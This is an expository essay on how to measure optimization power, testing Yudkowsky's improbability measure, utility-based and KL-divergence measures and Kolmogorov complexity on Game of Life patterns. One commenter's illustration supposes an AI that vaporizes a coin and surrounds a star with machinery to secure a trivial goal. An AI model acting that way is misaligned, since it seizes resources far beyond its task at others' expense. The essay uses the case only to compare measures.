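# Measuring optimization power by the cost of constructing a pattern

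## What a measure of optimization has to do, and why the Game of Life is used to test it

Researchers on agency use "optimization" broadly, to mean that the state of a system gets better over time by some criterion. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, gives the examples of a probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater and a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. People, biological evolution and a computer minimizing a function also optimize in this sense. These processes produce arrangements of matter that would rarely occur otherwise, and a measure of optimization has to quantify how much optimizing a given arrangement took.

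The usual measure of optimization, from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is how improbable an outcome at least as good would have been if nothing had been steering toward it. Rival measures start from the resources needed to bring the outcome about. A reader's comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) argues for this second approach with the example of picking up a water bottle, which is trivial when the bottle is beside you and vastly harder when you must first construct it out of matter at thermal equilibrium. The goal and the result are the same in both cases, but the commenter wants the measure to reflect the difference in difficulty. Yudkowsky, replying to readers of his own post, had treated "how much effort something takes" as separate from what he was measuring.

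Nobody can calculate the full construction cost of a real bottle, so it helps to start with a world small enough that we can do the calculation.

### One rule on a grid

Conway's Game of Life, or Life, is a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under a fixed rule. The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised it in 1970. The grid is square and endless, and each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. LifeWiki, an encyclopedia that Life enthusiasts maintain, gives the rule in its article *Conway's Game of Life*. A live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three, and otherwise stays live. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and otherwise stays dead.

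A "block" is four live cells in a two-by-two square. Each touches the other three, so all of them survive. Twelve dead cells surround the square; the eight along its sides touch two live cells each, and the four at its corners touch one. None touches three, so no new cells are born and the block doesn't change.

Now take three live cells in a row, a "blinker". Here is the number of live neighbours for each cell in the area, with brackets around the live ones:

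```
 1   2   3   2   1
 1  [1] [2] [1]  1
 1   2   3   2   1
```

In a horizontal row of three live cells, the two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell have three and come to life. The row becomes a column, and one step later the same rules turn it back into a row.

A still life is a finite pattern that does not change, such as the block. When enthusiasts count still lifes, they exclude patterns that split into separately stable parts. Otherwise, as the Life Lexicon, a dictionary of the game's terms, explains, there would be infinitely many still lifes of eight cells, because two blocks far apart also stay unchanged. A glider is a five-cell pattern that reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Patterns that travel in this way are called spaceships. A soup is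 a region of random cells left to run. Most soups keep changing for a while and then settle into scattered still lifes and blinkers, often with a few gliders that travel away for ever.

A predecessor of a pattern is one that turns into it after one step, or after a stated number of steps. If one cell is removed from a block, the three remaining cells survive because each has two live neighbours, and the empty corner comes to life because it has three. The three-cell corner is therefore a predecessor of the block. The block is also its own predecessor. Another predecessor is a block with a lone live cell a thousand squares away, because the lone cell dies at once. Every pattern in Life has exactly one future, but it may have infinitely many predecessors or none. A finite pattern with no predecessor is called an orphan, and it can occur only at the first step.

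### Why Life suits the purpose

Each step in the Game of Life is fully determined by the step before, so the same starting pattern always produces the same history. Anyone can therefore check what would have happened from a different starting pattern by running it. The complete rules fit in a few lines.

Life's few lines of rules still produce rich behavior. Life patterns can compute anything an algorithm can. *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (Salo and Törmä, 2022) cites the stronger result that Life can simulate every two-dimensional cellular automaton, including itself, by using a large block of cells to represent each simulated cell. A measure that works in Life has therefore been tested on more than simple shapes.

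Life also has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the designer sets that boundary beforehand. In Life, a machine, the thing it builds and the debris around them are all cells following the same rule, so anyone who wants to credit the machine with the result must first identify which cells make up the machine.

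Life also has a rough list of what it takes to construct many of its objects, while no comparable list exists for water bottles. For decades, enthusiasts have worked out glider syntheses, which are recipes for making objects by crashing gliders together. LifeWiki's *Glider synthesis* records that by December 2025 they had one for every still life of up to 23 cells.

Life loses information, which makes it a poor model of physics in one respect. Many different pasts can lead to the same present state in Life, whereas the microscopic laws of physics, as far as anyone knows, preserve all information. The physicist Charles Bennett, whose work on complexity supplies much of the theory in this area, used a reversible automaton as his toy example in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). Results in Life that depend on lost information may not carry over to physics.

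### Programs and bits

A program is a finite string of zeros and ones that a computer takes as instructions. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run anything that any other computer can run, because it can simulate the other machine. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, imagines a monkey typing zeros and ones at random while a universal computer executes them. Often the computation never stops, but sometimes it prints an output and halts. The monkey has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of typing any particular n-bit program, so it is far more likely to type a given short program than a given long one. Printing a million zeros takes only a line of code, while printing a record of a million coin tosses typically takes about a million bits, roughly the length of the record itself. The choice of universal computer matters little, because a program for one machine can run on another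 with a simulator of the first machine placed in front of it, and the simulator adds the same number of bits to every program.

A bit is also a unit of improbability. An event with probability p has an improbability of −log₂ p bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. Altair gives the example of flipping a coin three times and wanting heads. Getting three heads has a probability of 1/8, which is 3 bits. Getting at least two has a probability of 1/2, which is 1 bit. Getting at least one has a probability of 7/8, which is only 0.19 bits because almost any result would do. The two meanings of "bit" agree when a monkey types a program at random, since typing one particular n-bit program has n bits of improbability.

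### Five patterns to test on

The block comes first because it is about as easy to make as anything in Life, so a measure of optimization that gives it a high score is flawed. According to LifeWiki, blocks make up 30.9% of all the objects in Catagolue, an online census of what soups leave behind. Life Lexicon's *Block* entry says that two colliding gliders can produce a block in six ways.

The second pattern is a square of 100 by 100 cells, each set by a coin toss. It has no structure or purpose, and any other square made this way would have served as well. Yet writing down this particular one takes about 10,000 bits.

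Gemini, by contrast, is a machine. Andrew Wade built it in 2010, and it was the first constructed spaceship to travel in a direction other than horizontal, vertical or diagonal. Its 846,278 live cells lie in a box more than four million cells on each side, so only about one cell in 21 million is live. Gemini has two identical halves with a stream of gliders running between them. The gliders carry instructions for each half to build a new copy of itself and delete the old one. According to LifeWiki's *Gemini*, each cycle takes 33,699,586 steps and moves the whole pattern 5,120 cells along one axis and 1,024 along the other. Annelid surpassed it in size in 2026, but Gemini remains the clearest case of a pattern that looks as if it took deliberate work to make. The smallest known recipe for building it directly from gliders uses 173,449 of them, according to LifeWiki's *Did you know*. That count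 excludes encoded recipes, in which a few gliders set up a machine that then does the building.

The fourth pattern is chicken wire, an agar (an infinite pattern that repeats in space and time). Life Lexicon's *Chicken wire* shows the small tile that generates the simplest version. Half the cells in the plane are live, and no cell ever changes. One sentence is enough to describe the pattern, but it has infinitely many live cells, which is awkward for any measure that starts from a finite stock of material.

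The fifth pattern is a still life of a few hundred cells. It contains a patch that all of its predecessors must already contain, so no collision of gliders can build it. Salo and Törmä found the first example in 2022. Enthusiasts have since shrunk it, and LifeWiki's *Unique father problem* lists the record as 154 live cells, from April 2025.

### What to ask of a measure

There is no settled definition from which to read off the right scores. Chu (2008), in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, observed that after two decades of research on complex systems there was still no agreement on what complexity is. Sensible-sounding demands can also combine badly. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) considers someone with a utility function u, a default distribution p over outcomes, and a distribution pₐ that results from taking an action. Its first six demands are that the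 measure vary continuously, that it ignore a rescaling of u, that it ignore a constant added to u, that it be zero when expected utility does not change, that it rise strictly with expected utility, and that it average properly over mixtures of actions. Each seems mild. The post proves that together they force the measure to be the expected value of a rescaled utility function, for instance

(E[u] under pₐ − E[u] under p) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)),

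where x₁ and x₂ are two outcomes fixed in advance as a yardstick. That is expected utility again, in different units.

One commenter showed a weakness in the demands with an example. Someone who wants income can take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, a measure that meets the demands assigns it more optimization, though the robbery is surely harder to pull off. A reply defends the demands by suggesting that perhaps only useful optimization should count. That is a fair aim, but it calls for a measure of benefit rather than difficulty. A measure of difficulty has to ignore desirability, so the demands on it are different. It should be low for trivial things and for random things, high for things that needed work, independent of arbitrary choices, defined for every target, and possible to estimate.

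The measure should give low scores to both very orderly and random patterns, which distinguishes it from a measure of disorder. Bennett wants a string of zeros and a string of coin tosses both to count as simple, because a tiny loop prints the zeros and the tosses have no organization to explain. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson discusses a related puzzle from a conference talk: the entropy of a closed system only rises, while its "interestingness" seems to rise, peak and then fall. The demand that random patterns score low is probably the easiest of the five to dispute. Someone might have wanted one particular random square, and producing it cell for cell would take real work. Yudkowsky raises the same worry about a random-looking run of thirty coin flips. The demand makes sense if any random square would do, but it is much less convincing if the exact cells matter.

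To make "needed work" precise, Bennett proposes a "slow growth law", under which complexity, however one defines it, must not increase quickly except by an unlikely accident. A flask of sterile broth does not turn into a bacterial culture overnight. If a single bacterium is added, it does, but most of the complexity arrived with the bacterium, and its billions of descendants add little. The law rules out some attractive measures, such as the amount of information that distant pieces share. One hammer blow to a piece of glass increases that amount suddenly, because the fragments have matching surfaces. In Life, the corresponding test is to run the rule for ten steps and see whether a pattern that was easy to construct has become one that is hard to construct.

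It is hard to make a measure of optimization independent of arbitrary choices. Changing the universal computer only shifts description lengths by a constant, which is tolerable for large objects but can overwhelm the description lengths of small ones. Changing the baseline for a probability can distort the measure more, as the block shows. If a coin toss sets each cell, the chance that a given four-by-four square holds a block with a clear border is 1 in 65,536, or 16 bits. After the soup has run, the chance of a block at a given place is about 1 in 473 by LifeWiki's figure, or 8.9 bits. The change of baseline therefore removes nearly half the bits for the same block in the same place. The commenter with the water bottle thought that finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem".

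A measure should also assign a value to every target, including chicken wire and the unbuildable still life. Infinity is acceptable if it means that no amount of resources would be enough to build the target. The definition should not break down or need a special clause for each awkward case.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate optimization power exactly for most real problems, but he keeps it as a standard to compare against. An estimate that gives only a bound is often enough. The 173,449-glider recipe for Gemini proves that building it takes at most that many gliders, and any recipe with fewer gliders would lower that bound.

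## Optimization power as the improbability of an outcome

Yudkowsky set out his measure of optimization power in *Optimization* in September 2008 and returned to it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure over those outcomes, which sets how much weight each one carries. If the number of outcomes is finite, you can give each one the same weight and count them.

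1. Take the outcome that actually happened.
2. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, including that one.
3. Divide the weight of this collection by the weight of all the outcomes together.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the result and change its sign, which gives a number of bits.

If x is the outcome and P is the measure, scaled so that all the outcomes together weigh 1, then

optimization power of x = −log₂ P(outcomes at least as good as x).

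The best of eight equally weighted outcomes scores 3 bits. The second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good, and the worst scores 0. A score of 20 bits means that about one in a million outcomes is at least as good. Yudkowsky gives a Toyota Corolla as an example of a very high score. Hardly any of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make as good a car. Some would make a better one, so the Corolla is not optimal, although it is highly optimized.

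The second step keeps random results from scoring well. A square of 100 by 100 coin tosses scores zero for someone who would accept any square, because every outcome is at least as good, but it scores 10,000 bits for someone who wanted exactly the square that came up. Anyone could therefore cheat by seeing an outcome and then declaring that something wanted it. To prevent this, Yudkowsky accepts a preference only if stating it shortens the overall description of events. His example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008, is a lottery that "wanted" six particular numbers to win on a particular day. That hypothesis fits the draw perfectly, but it is so complicated that nobody should have given it much credence beforehand.

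For the test patterns from Life, the score depends heavily on the choice of weights. If the weights come from setting each cell by a coin toss, and the goal is one exact pattern, the score in bits is the number of cells in the box, whatever the pattern is. Gemini, the self-copying spaceship, occupies a box of about 18 trillion cells and scores about 18 trillion bits, the same as an empty box of that size. Chicken wire and the empty plane both score infinitely many bits. The still life that no gliders can build scores the same as any junk pattern in a box of its size.

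### What would have happened otherwise

Weighting outcomes equally can give misleading results outside Life too. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines an ordering with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top and a huge number of ways of breaking them underneath. With equal weights, anyone who wants the laws of physics to continue would count as an extremely powerful optimizer. The obvious remedy is to weight outcomes by how likely they would be without an optimizer. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote the post, call these weights the default distribution.

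The discussion under their post includes an example in which a robot tidies a room. The room can end up either tidy or untidy, and the robot's owner puts the chance that it would be tidy without the robot at 1/2048. No outcome ranks higher than a tidy room, so the robot's score is −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits. An owner who put that chance at 1/4096 would credit the robot with 12 bits for the same work.

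Garrett Baker, another commenter, objected to this dependence on belief. Someone who understood the robot completely would know that it was going to tidy the room and would see nothing improbable in the result, so more knowledge would seem to make the robot less of an optimizer. Altair replied that Yudkowsky's measure is deliberately relative to a prior, which is what you would expect if you believed that no optimizer was present. Learning about the robot doesn't change that expectation. The commenter who proposed the robot added that an experiment could replace the beliefs, by setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and comparing the results.

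Altair's reply works well for a robot that someone can carry out of the room, but it is harder to apply in Life, which is deterministic. A single run without the machine produces one outcome with probability 1. Any better outcome has a default probability of zero, so a machine that achieves one scores infinitely many bits, however slight the improvement. To get a finite score, the experimenter has to add randomness, for instance by surrounding the site with soup, and the score then depends on the soup.

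Removing the optimizer is also hard to define, as Altair had pointed out in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). The matter that makes up the optimizer could vanish, or it could stay where it is and do nothing, but it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. If a program can affect the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, the default would give equal weight to each of the 2^1,000,000,000 signals it could send in a second. Altair disliked this, partly because forest fires have no output channel and partly because noise can do a lot of damage. For example, a car whose controls move at random swerves and hits things instead of staying parked, as it would with no driver. The same choice arises in Life, where you can delete a machine by killing all its cells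 or by setting each cell with a coin toss, and the random cells may throw out debris that wrecks everything nearby.

A passage from Abram Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023), quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures*, extends this problem. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you'll arrive, but not which turns the friend will take. To measure the friend's optimization power, you compare the arrival with what random turns would have achieved. But you don't think the turns are random, because you believe the friend is heading for the airport. You have to ignore the friend's purpose while keeping everything else you know about the city, which requires having already identified the friend as an agent. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

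A separate problem with treating the bits as evidence of an optimizer, as Yudkowsky does, is that they measure only how unlikely the result is without one. Evidence also depends on how likely the result is if an optimizer is present. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* supposes that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then count against there being one, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

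### Power and effort

Yudkowsky's score depends on which outcome occurred and not on how it came about. The commenter with the water bottle, writing under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, also imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. A great deal of effort can also produce a low score. Another commenter, replying to Yudkowsky's post, describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then surrounds a star with machinery to power an endless check that the coin is really gone. This scores only about 1 bit, because the coin already had an even chance of not landing heads.

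A different default distribution can fix the case of the buttons. If the default is that somebody presses one of the two at random, the best world had a probability of one half and scores 1 bit, while the taco scores 0. The remaining bits belong to whoever wired up the button. The commenter considered this fix but thought it circular, and so saw the default as the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the default should make it likely in Berkeley and unlikely in the desert. But to set those probabilities you must already know what makes tacos hard to get in deserts, which is what the measure was supposed to be used to work out.

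Yudkowsky keeps effort separate because the difficulty of a search depends on who is searching. He gave this reason to a reader who had suggested that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single smooth hill, even if both summits are equally rare. He wrote in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that natural selection climbs a slope in small steps, while a person might work out the slope's shape and leap. Neither sets the slope's true difficulty, and the only neutral standard he recognizes is random selection.

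The bits do measure the work needed to get an outcome if the only method is random selection. Someone who can only draw outcomes from the default distribution and check them needs 2ⁿ draws on average to get an n-bit result. The owner of the messy room would have to look through about 2,048 such rooms to find one that was tidy by luck. Optimization power is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the average number of draws needed by a searcher with no better method.

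Hardly anyone searches like that, and another reader's example shows why this matters. One task is to output ten million bits in which no two neighboring bits differ. The other is to output ten million bits that form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. The first has only two solutions, all zeros and all ones, so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits. There are far more pleasant songs, so the second scores less, even though it is hard and a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first only looks easy because we see the short program at once. If you had to guess blindly and a tester answered only yes or no, it would be the harder of the two. That is true, but a later commenter noted that it depends on the tester giving only yes-or-no answers. If the tester instead reported how close each attempt came, a searcher could fix the first string bit by bit, and the song would again be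 the harder task.

To account for effort, Yudkowsky proposed in *Optimization* to measure intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. A commenter there remarked that without such a correction, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which always finds the top outcome by trying everything. The economist Robin Hanson objected to the division, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was naive. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind hits a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computing. Dividing by "resources" also requires a common currency for time, memory and materials. Market prices would supply one, but only by relying on the judgment of the traders who set them. Yudkowsky allowed that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which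 ranks one mind above another if it does better with the same resources but doesn't measure how much better.

A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes power from effort. You can observe power from outside, through the effects that minds have on the world, regardless of how they search. Effort is closer to a running time, such as the number of rounds of search multiplied by the time each round takes, and it depends heavily on the searcher.

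*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) calls it striking that the discussion had made no use of computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory a problem requires. One reply proposed regret, the gap between the payoff of the best possible strategy and the payoff of the strategy in use. The comparison can be limited to algorithms that run within a given time. Regret is useful for grading a searcher, but it does not measure how hard an outcome is to produce, since a perfect strategy has zero regret whether its task was trivial or nearly impossible. A measure of outcomes can still borrow the idea of looking for the adequate method that needs the fewest resources instead of the method someone happened to use, because that method does not depend on the searcher.

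### Why utilities do not help

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. The second best of three scores the same whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that would reflect such differences. One attempt measured every outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome on the list, but then the score changes if someone adds a dreadful outcome that cannot happen. In *Optimisation Measures* they worked instead from the six demands listed earlier. With p for the default distribution, pₐ for the distribution after action a and E[u | p] for the expected utility under p, the exact conditions on the measure OP(p, pₐ, u) are:

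| Demand | Condition |
|---|---|
| Continuity | OP varies continuously with p, pₐ and u |
| Invariance under positive scaling | OP(p, pₐ, αu) = OP(p, pₐ, u) for every α > 0 |
| Invariance under translation | OP(p, pₐ, u + β) = OP(p, pₐ, u) for every β |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | OP(p, pₐ, u) = 0 if E[u \| pₐ] = E[u \| p] |
| Strict monotonicity | OP(p, pₐ, u) > OP(p, p_b, u) if E[u \| pₐ] > E[u \| p_b] |
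| Convex-linearity | OP(p, λpₐ + (1−λ)p_b, u) = λ OP(p, pₐ, u) + (1−λ) OP(p, p_b, u) for λ from 0 to 1 |

The proof that these lead back to expected utility is short. Any pₐ is a mixture of certainties, in which you get outcome x for sure with probability pₐ(x). Convex-linearity therefore turns OP into an average, Σ pₐ(x) f(x), where f(x) is the score for getting x with certainty. So f gives each outcome a number, and we rank gambles by their average number, exactly as we do with a utility function. By strict monotonicity, f and u rank the gambles in the same order. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that f and u can differ only in their scale and their zero point, so f(x) = c·u(x) + d with c > 0. The fourth demand makes the average of f under p equal to zero, which fixes d, and what remains is

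OP(p, pₐ, u) = c · (E[u | pₐ] − E[u | p]).

The two invariance requirements affect only c, which must shrink in proportion as u is scaled up. One choice is to divide by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Another is the earlier formula, which uses two reference outcomes x₁ and x₂ and works for any u that ranks x₁ above x₂. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel leave open whether some subtler c could produce an interesting measure, but they take the result as moderately strong evidence that none will.

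The theorem does not apply to Yudkowsky's measure because the measure violates three of its requirements: continuity, a score of zero when expected utility is unchanged, and strict monotonicity. A counterexample to strict monotonicity has three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of one third. An action that always yields the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that yields the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

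This is acceptable in a measure of difficulty, since getting the rare top outcome half the time may well be harder than always getting the middling one. A more awkward result is that doing nothing can produce a positive score. Someone who wants a high number and rolls a fair die averages about 1 bit per roll without influencing the roll. Subtracting that average would fix this case.

### The least disturbance that does as well

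Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. *Optimisation Measures* describes his proposal, which starts from a measure of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is then the least disturbance that would achieve a result at least as good. If a robot tidies a room and also repaints the ceiling, and nobody cares about the repainting, only the disturbance needed for the tidying counts.

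For the disturbance, the post uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log₂(q(x)/p(x)).

If the outcomes come from q, this is the average number of bits of evidence each one gives for q over p. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them usually changes its value. Garrabrant's measure is the smallest value of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with at least as much expected utility as pₐ. When an action makes things worse, a matching formula gives a negative score whose size is the least disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the default. The combined measure meets the first five demands. It isn't linear, so it scores an action's whole distribution of outcomes, and that score is not an average of scores for single outcomes.

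The order of the two distributions matters a good deal. For the room with a default chance of 1/2048, robots of varying reliability score as follows, in bits:

| Chance of a tidy room | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged | Least D(p‖p′), as in the post | Least D(p′‖p), the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2048 (no robot) | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 0.99 | 4.50 |
| 99.9% | 10.99 | 9.95 | 10.98 |
| 100% | 11 | infinite | 11 |

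In the post's version, a robot that never fails gets an infinite score, because an untidy room has zero probability with the robot but is almost certain by default. That score seems too high for tidying a room. The reverse version gives the familiar 11 bits.

The agreement in the last row is no accident. Suppose we use the reverse version and ask for a guarantee, so that p′ may include only outcomes at least as good as x. Call the set of those outcomes S, and let p_S be the default distribution with everything outside S struck out and the rest scaled up to a total of 1. For any p′ confined to S,

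D(p′‖p) = D(p′‖p_S) + log₂(1/p(S)).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when p′ equals p_S. The least possible disturbance is therefore log₂(1/p(S)), which is Yudkowsky's optimization power. His measure is thus the smallest change to the default distribution, in bits, that guarantees a result this good.

That calculation still depends on the default distribution, so every difficulty in choosing one remains. But MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention that other measures would work in place of KL divergence. One could instead minimize the number of gliders, the length of a program in bits or the number of computing steps. None of these requires a view about what would have happened otherwise, though one still has to choose which parts or which computer to count with.

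## Description length as the measure

Of these alternatives, program length has the most theory behind it. For a universal computer U, the description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is

K(x) = length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

As Hutter explains in *Algorithmic information theory* (2007), no algorithm can compute K(x) for every string x, but the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). A finite Life pattern also has a description length once we fix a way of writing patterns as bits.

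The theory works best if no program is the beginning of another, so that the computer can detect where each program ends. Bennett's monkey types a given program with probability 2^(−length), and since it then completes at most one program, these probabilities add up to at most 1. We also need the conditional version K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer has y as input.

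Most strings have no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, so fewer than one in 2^c of the n-bit strings have a K below n − c. Among squares of 100 by 100 cells, fewer than one in a thousand have a description shorter than 9,990 bits.

### Two theorems

Placing a simulator in front of a program, as described earlier, is all it takes to prove the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin published in the 1960s. If s is a program that makes U simulate another universal computer V, then

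K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of s.

A simulator in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged. Neither simulator depends on x, so the two versions of K differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however large x is. That number can be large, because for any one pattern, somebody could design a computer that prints it in response to a single bit.

The coding theorem connects short descriptions with high probability. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program prints x, which is the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs that print it. Szabo calls this the universal discrete semimeasure. The theorem states that

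K(x) = −log₂ m(x), give or take a constant.

One half of this follows because the shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum. The other half is that an object can't be likely only because many long programs print it. To see why, we can run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of the probability found for each output. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of one half, 2^(−k), we give x a codeword of k + 1 bits. The totals for all outputs sum to at most 1, so the codewords never run out. The shortest codeword for x has about −log₂ m(x) bits, and a fixed decoder turns it into a program for x.

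K is therefore a special case of Yudkowsky's optimization power, in which the goal is exactly x and the default distribution is the output of random programs. Under this default, an empty box of Gemini's size scores very little, whereas with equal weights it scored as much as Gemini.

### A deterministic world adds little

Anyone who knows the starting state of a deterministic world and the number of steps t can compute the state it reaches. A program can do the same, so

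K(state after t steps) ≤ K(start) + K(t) + a constant.

Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, plus a little more to mark where the number ends. A million steps of Life can therefore add only about 29 bits, apart from the constant. Describing one object in the debris instead of the whole grid also requires its coordinates, which take few bits as well.

Aaronson treats this bound as an obstacle because he wants a stand-in for entropy, and the entropy of a real system grows much faster than log t. His two remedies are to add randomness to the world or to allow only programs that run quickly. The bound is useful for a measure of construction, because it means that description length satisfies Bennett's slow growth law. Within a million steps, for example, a starting pattern that takes 1,000 bits to describe cannot grow into a target that takes 10,000.

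The bound limits only increases in K, which can fall sharply in a single step of Life. Suppose 10,000 sites are arranged in a square array, three cells apart, and a coin toss decides whether each site holds a live cell. The pattern takes about 10,000 bits to describe. No live cell has a live neighbour, and no dead cell has more than one, so in the next step every live cell dies and none are born, leaving a blank grid.

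### Optimization as a fall in description length

Altair's *Draft* on detecting optimization returns to the problem of someone who sees an outcome and then declares that it was the goal. Yudkowsky's answer was to reject goals that are too complicated to state, and Altair reaches a similar answer by analogy with a coin. After 20 heads in a row, you would conclude that the coin is not fair, even though a fair coin is as likely to produce 20 heads as any other sequence of 20 flips. The hypothesis "this coin always lands heads" predicts the result about a million times better than the fair coin does, which is enough to overcome its low prior probability. A hypothesis made to fit one jumbled sequence would predict that sequence equally well, but, as with Yudkowsky's lottery, its prior is too low for that to be enough.

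Altair takes all programs as the hypotheses and gives shorter ones more weight. The shortest program for an n-bit sequence x is K(x) bits long, so it has weight 2^(−K(x)). It predicts x with certainty, while a fair coin produces x with probability 2^(−n). The evidence against the fair coin is therefore about n − K(x) bits. This works even for patterns nobody would spot by eye, such as the binary digits of pi.

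Altair later went further and suggested that a system is objectively being optimized if the K of its state is falling, but added that the mathematics was unfinished. One argument for this is that goals ought to be compressible. An optimizer that stores its goal is part of the system it optimizes, so the goal has to be much smaller than a complete state. Dingle and Hutter (2026) offer some support, arguing that under certain circumstances the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely to have low complexity.

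The proposal fails as a measure of how much work an outcome took because of how it treats the blank grid. No state is simpler, so the best optimizer in Life would be whatever kills every cell. The 10,000 coin-tossed sites would count as a great deal of optimization, although all that happened was that isolated cells died. Building Gemini on an empty grid would raise K and so would count as the opposite of optimizing.

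Altair's argument about the coin holds up better than the definition. An orderly state is evidence that coin tosses didn't produce it. But it is evidence for an optimizer only if we can rule out more ordinary mechanisms, and in Life the rule itself is one such mechanism. A follow-up *Draft* is about how the analogy should apply to a whole trajectory of states, but it ends after distinguishing orderings that have a lowest state from those that don't.

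### What a fall costs in a reversible world

In a reversible world, running the rule backward recovers the start from the end. The bound from the previous argument therefore also applies backward, so the K of the whole world cannot fall by more than about log t. If the K of one part falls by more than that, the missing information must be elsewhere in the world.

Daniel C, who works with Aram Ebtekar on algorithmic thermodynamics, describes three ways to do this. Algorithmic thermodynamics takes the entropy of an individual physical state to be roughly the K of its description at a chosen level of detail. Ordinary entropy depends on the probabilities someone assigns to the states, so it has the odd result that a machine's capacity to do work changes when an observer's beliefs change. K depends only on the state and, to a small extent, the computer.

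The first way is to release waste heat into the surroundings, as a refrigerator does. The second is to absorb the information into memory. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who sorts gas molecules to one side of a room, must record where each one came from, because otherwise two different pasts would lead to the same present. As the gas becomes more orderly, the demon's memory fills up.

The third way uses knowledge that the agent already has. Suppose a tape holds 1,000 random bits and the agent's memory holds a copy. The agent flips every bit on the tape whose copy is a 1, which leaves the tape all zeros. The tape's K has dropped by about 1,000 bits, and nothing else has changed. The joint K of agent and tape stays at about 1,000 bits, because the agent still has the copy and could restore the tape by repeating the same flips.

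So K measures a real cost in such a world. As Daniel C points out, the K of the gas is both the least memory the demon needs for its records and the least it would have to know in advance to clear the disorder without them. If the molecules happen to follow a pattern, a demon that can compute needs less of either. But this is the cost of removing disorder, which is different from the cost of building a machine on a bare floor. K can also fall locally without anyone aiming for it. In Altair's own example, an ice cube has a lower K than the same amount of liquid water, and a pond freezes on a cold night without any help. In Life, clearing disorder doesn't even have this cost, because the 10,000 sites go blank without heating anything or filling anyone's memory.

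### Letting the goal choose the code

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) keeps the connection between optimizing and short descriptions, but measures length with a code that suits the goal. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions, as Morse code gives the letter "e" a single dot. If a model M₂ assigns state x the probability P(x|M₂), the ideal description of x has −log₂ P(x|M₂) bits. In Wentworth's example, a builder turns a pile of lumber into a house. If a house is likely under M₂, the finished house takes fewer bits to describe than the lumber, so building it shortens the description.

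Every utility function corresponds to a code of this kind. Suppose there are finitely many states with utilities u(x). Choose any a > 0 and let

P(x|M₂) = 2^(a·u(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^(a·u(x)) over all states.

The name of x then has log₂ Z − a·u(x) bits. If the agent's choices lead to a distribution M₁ over states, the expected length is

log₂ Z − a·E[u | M₁].

Since Z and a are fixed, minimizing the expected description length is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Conversely, any code defines a utility function, u(x) = log₂ P(x|M₂).

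For the same three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, setting a = 1 gives Z = 1 + 8 + 16 = 25 and names of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Always getting the middle outcome takes 1.64 bits, while an equal chance of the worst or the best takes 2.64 bits on average. The measure therefore ranks the certain outcome above the gamble, as expected utility does, whereas Yudkowsky's measure ranked the gamble higher.

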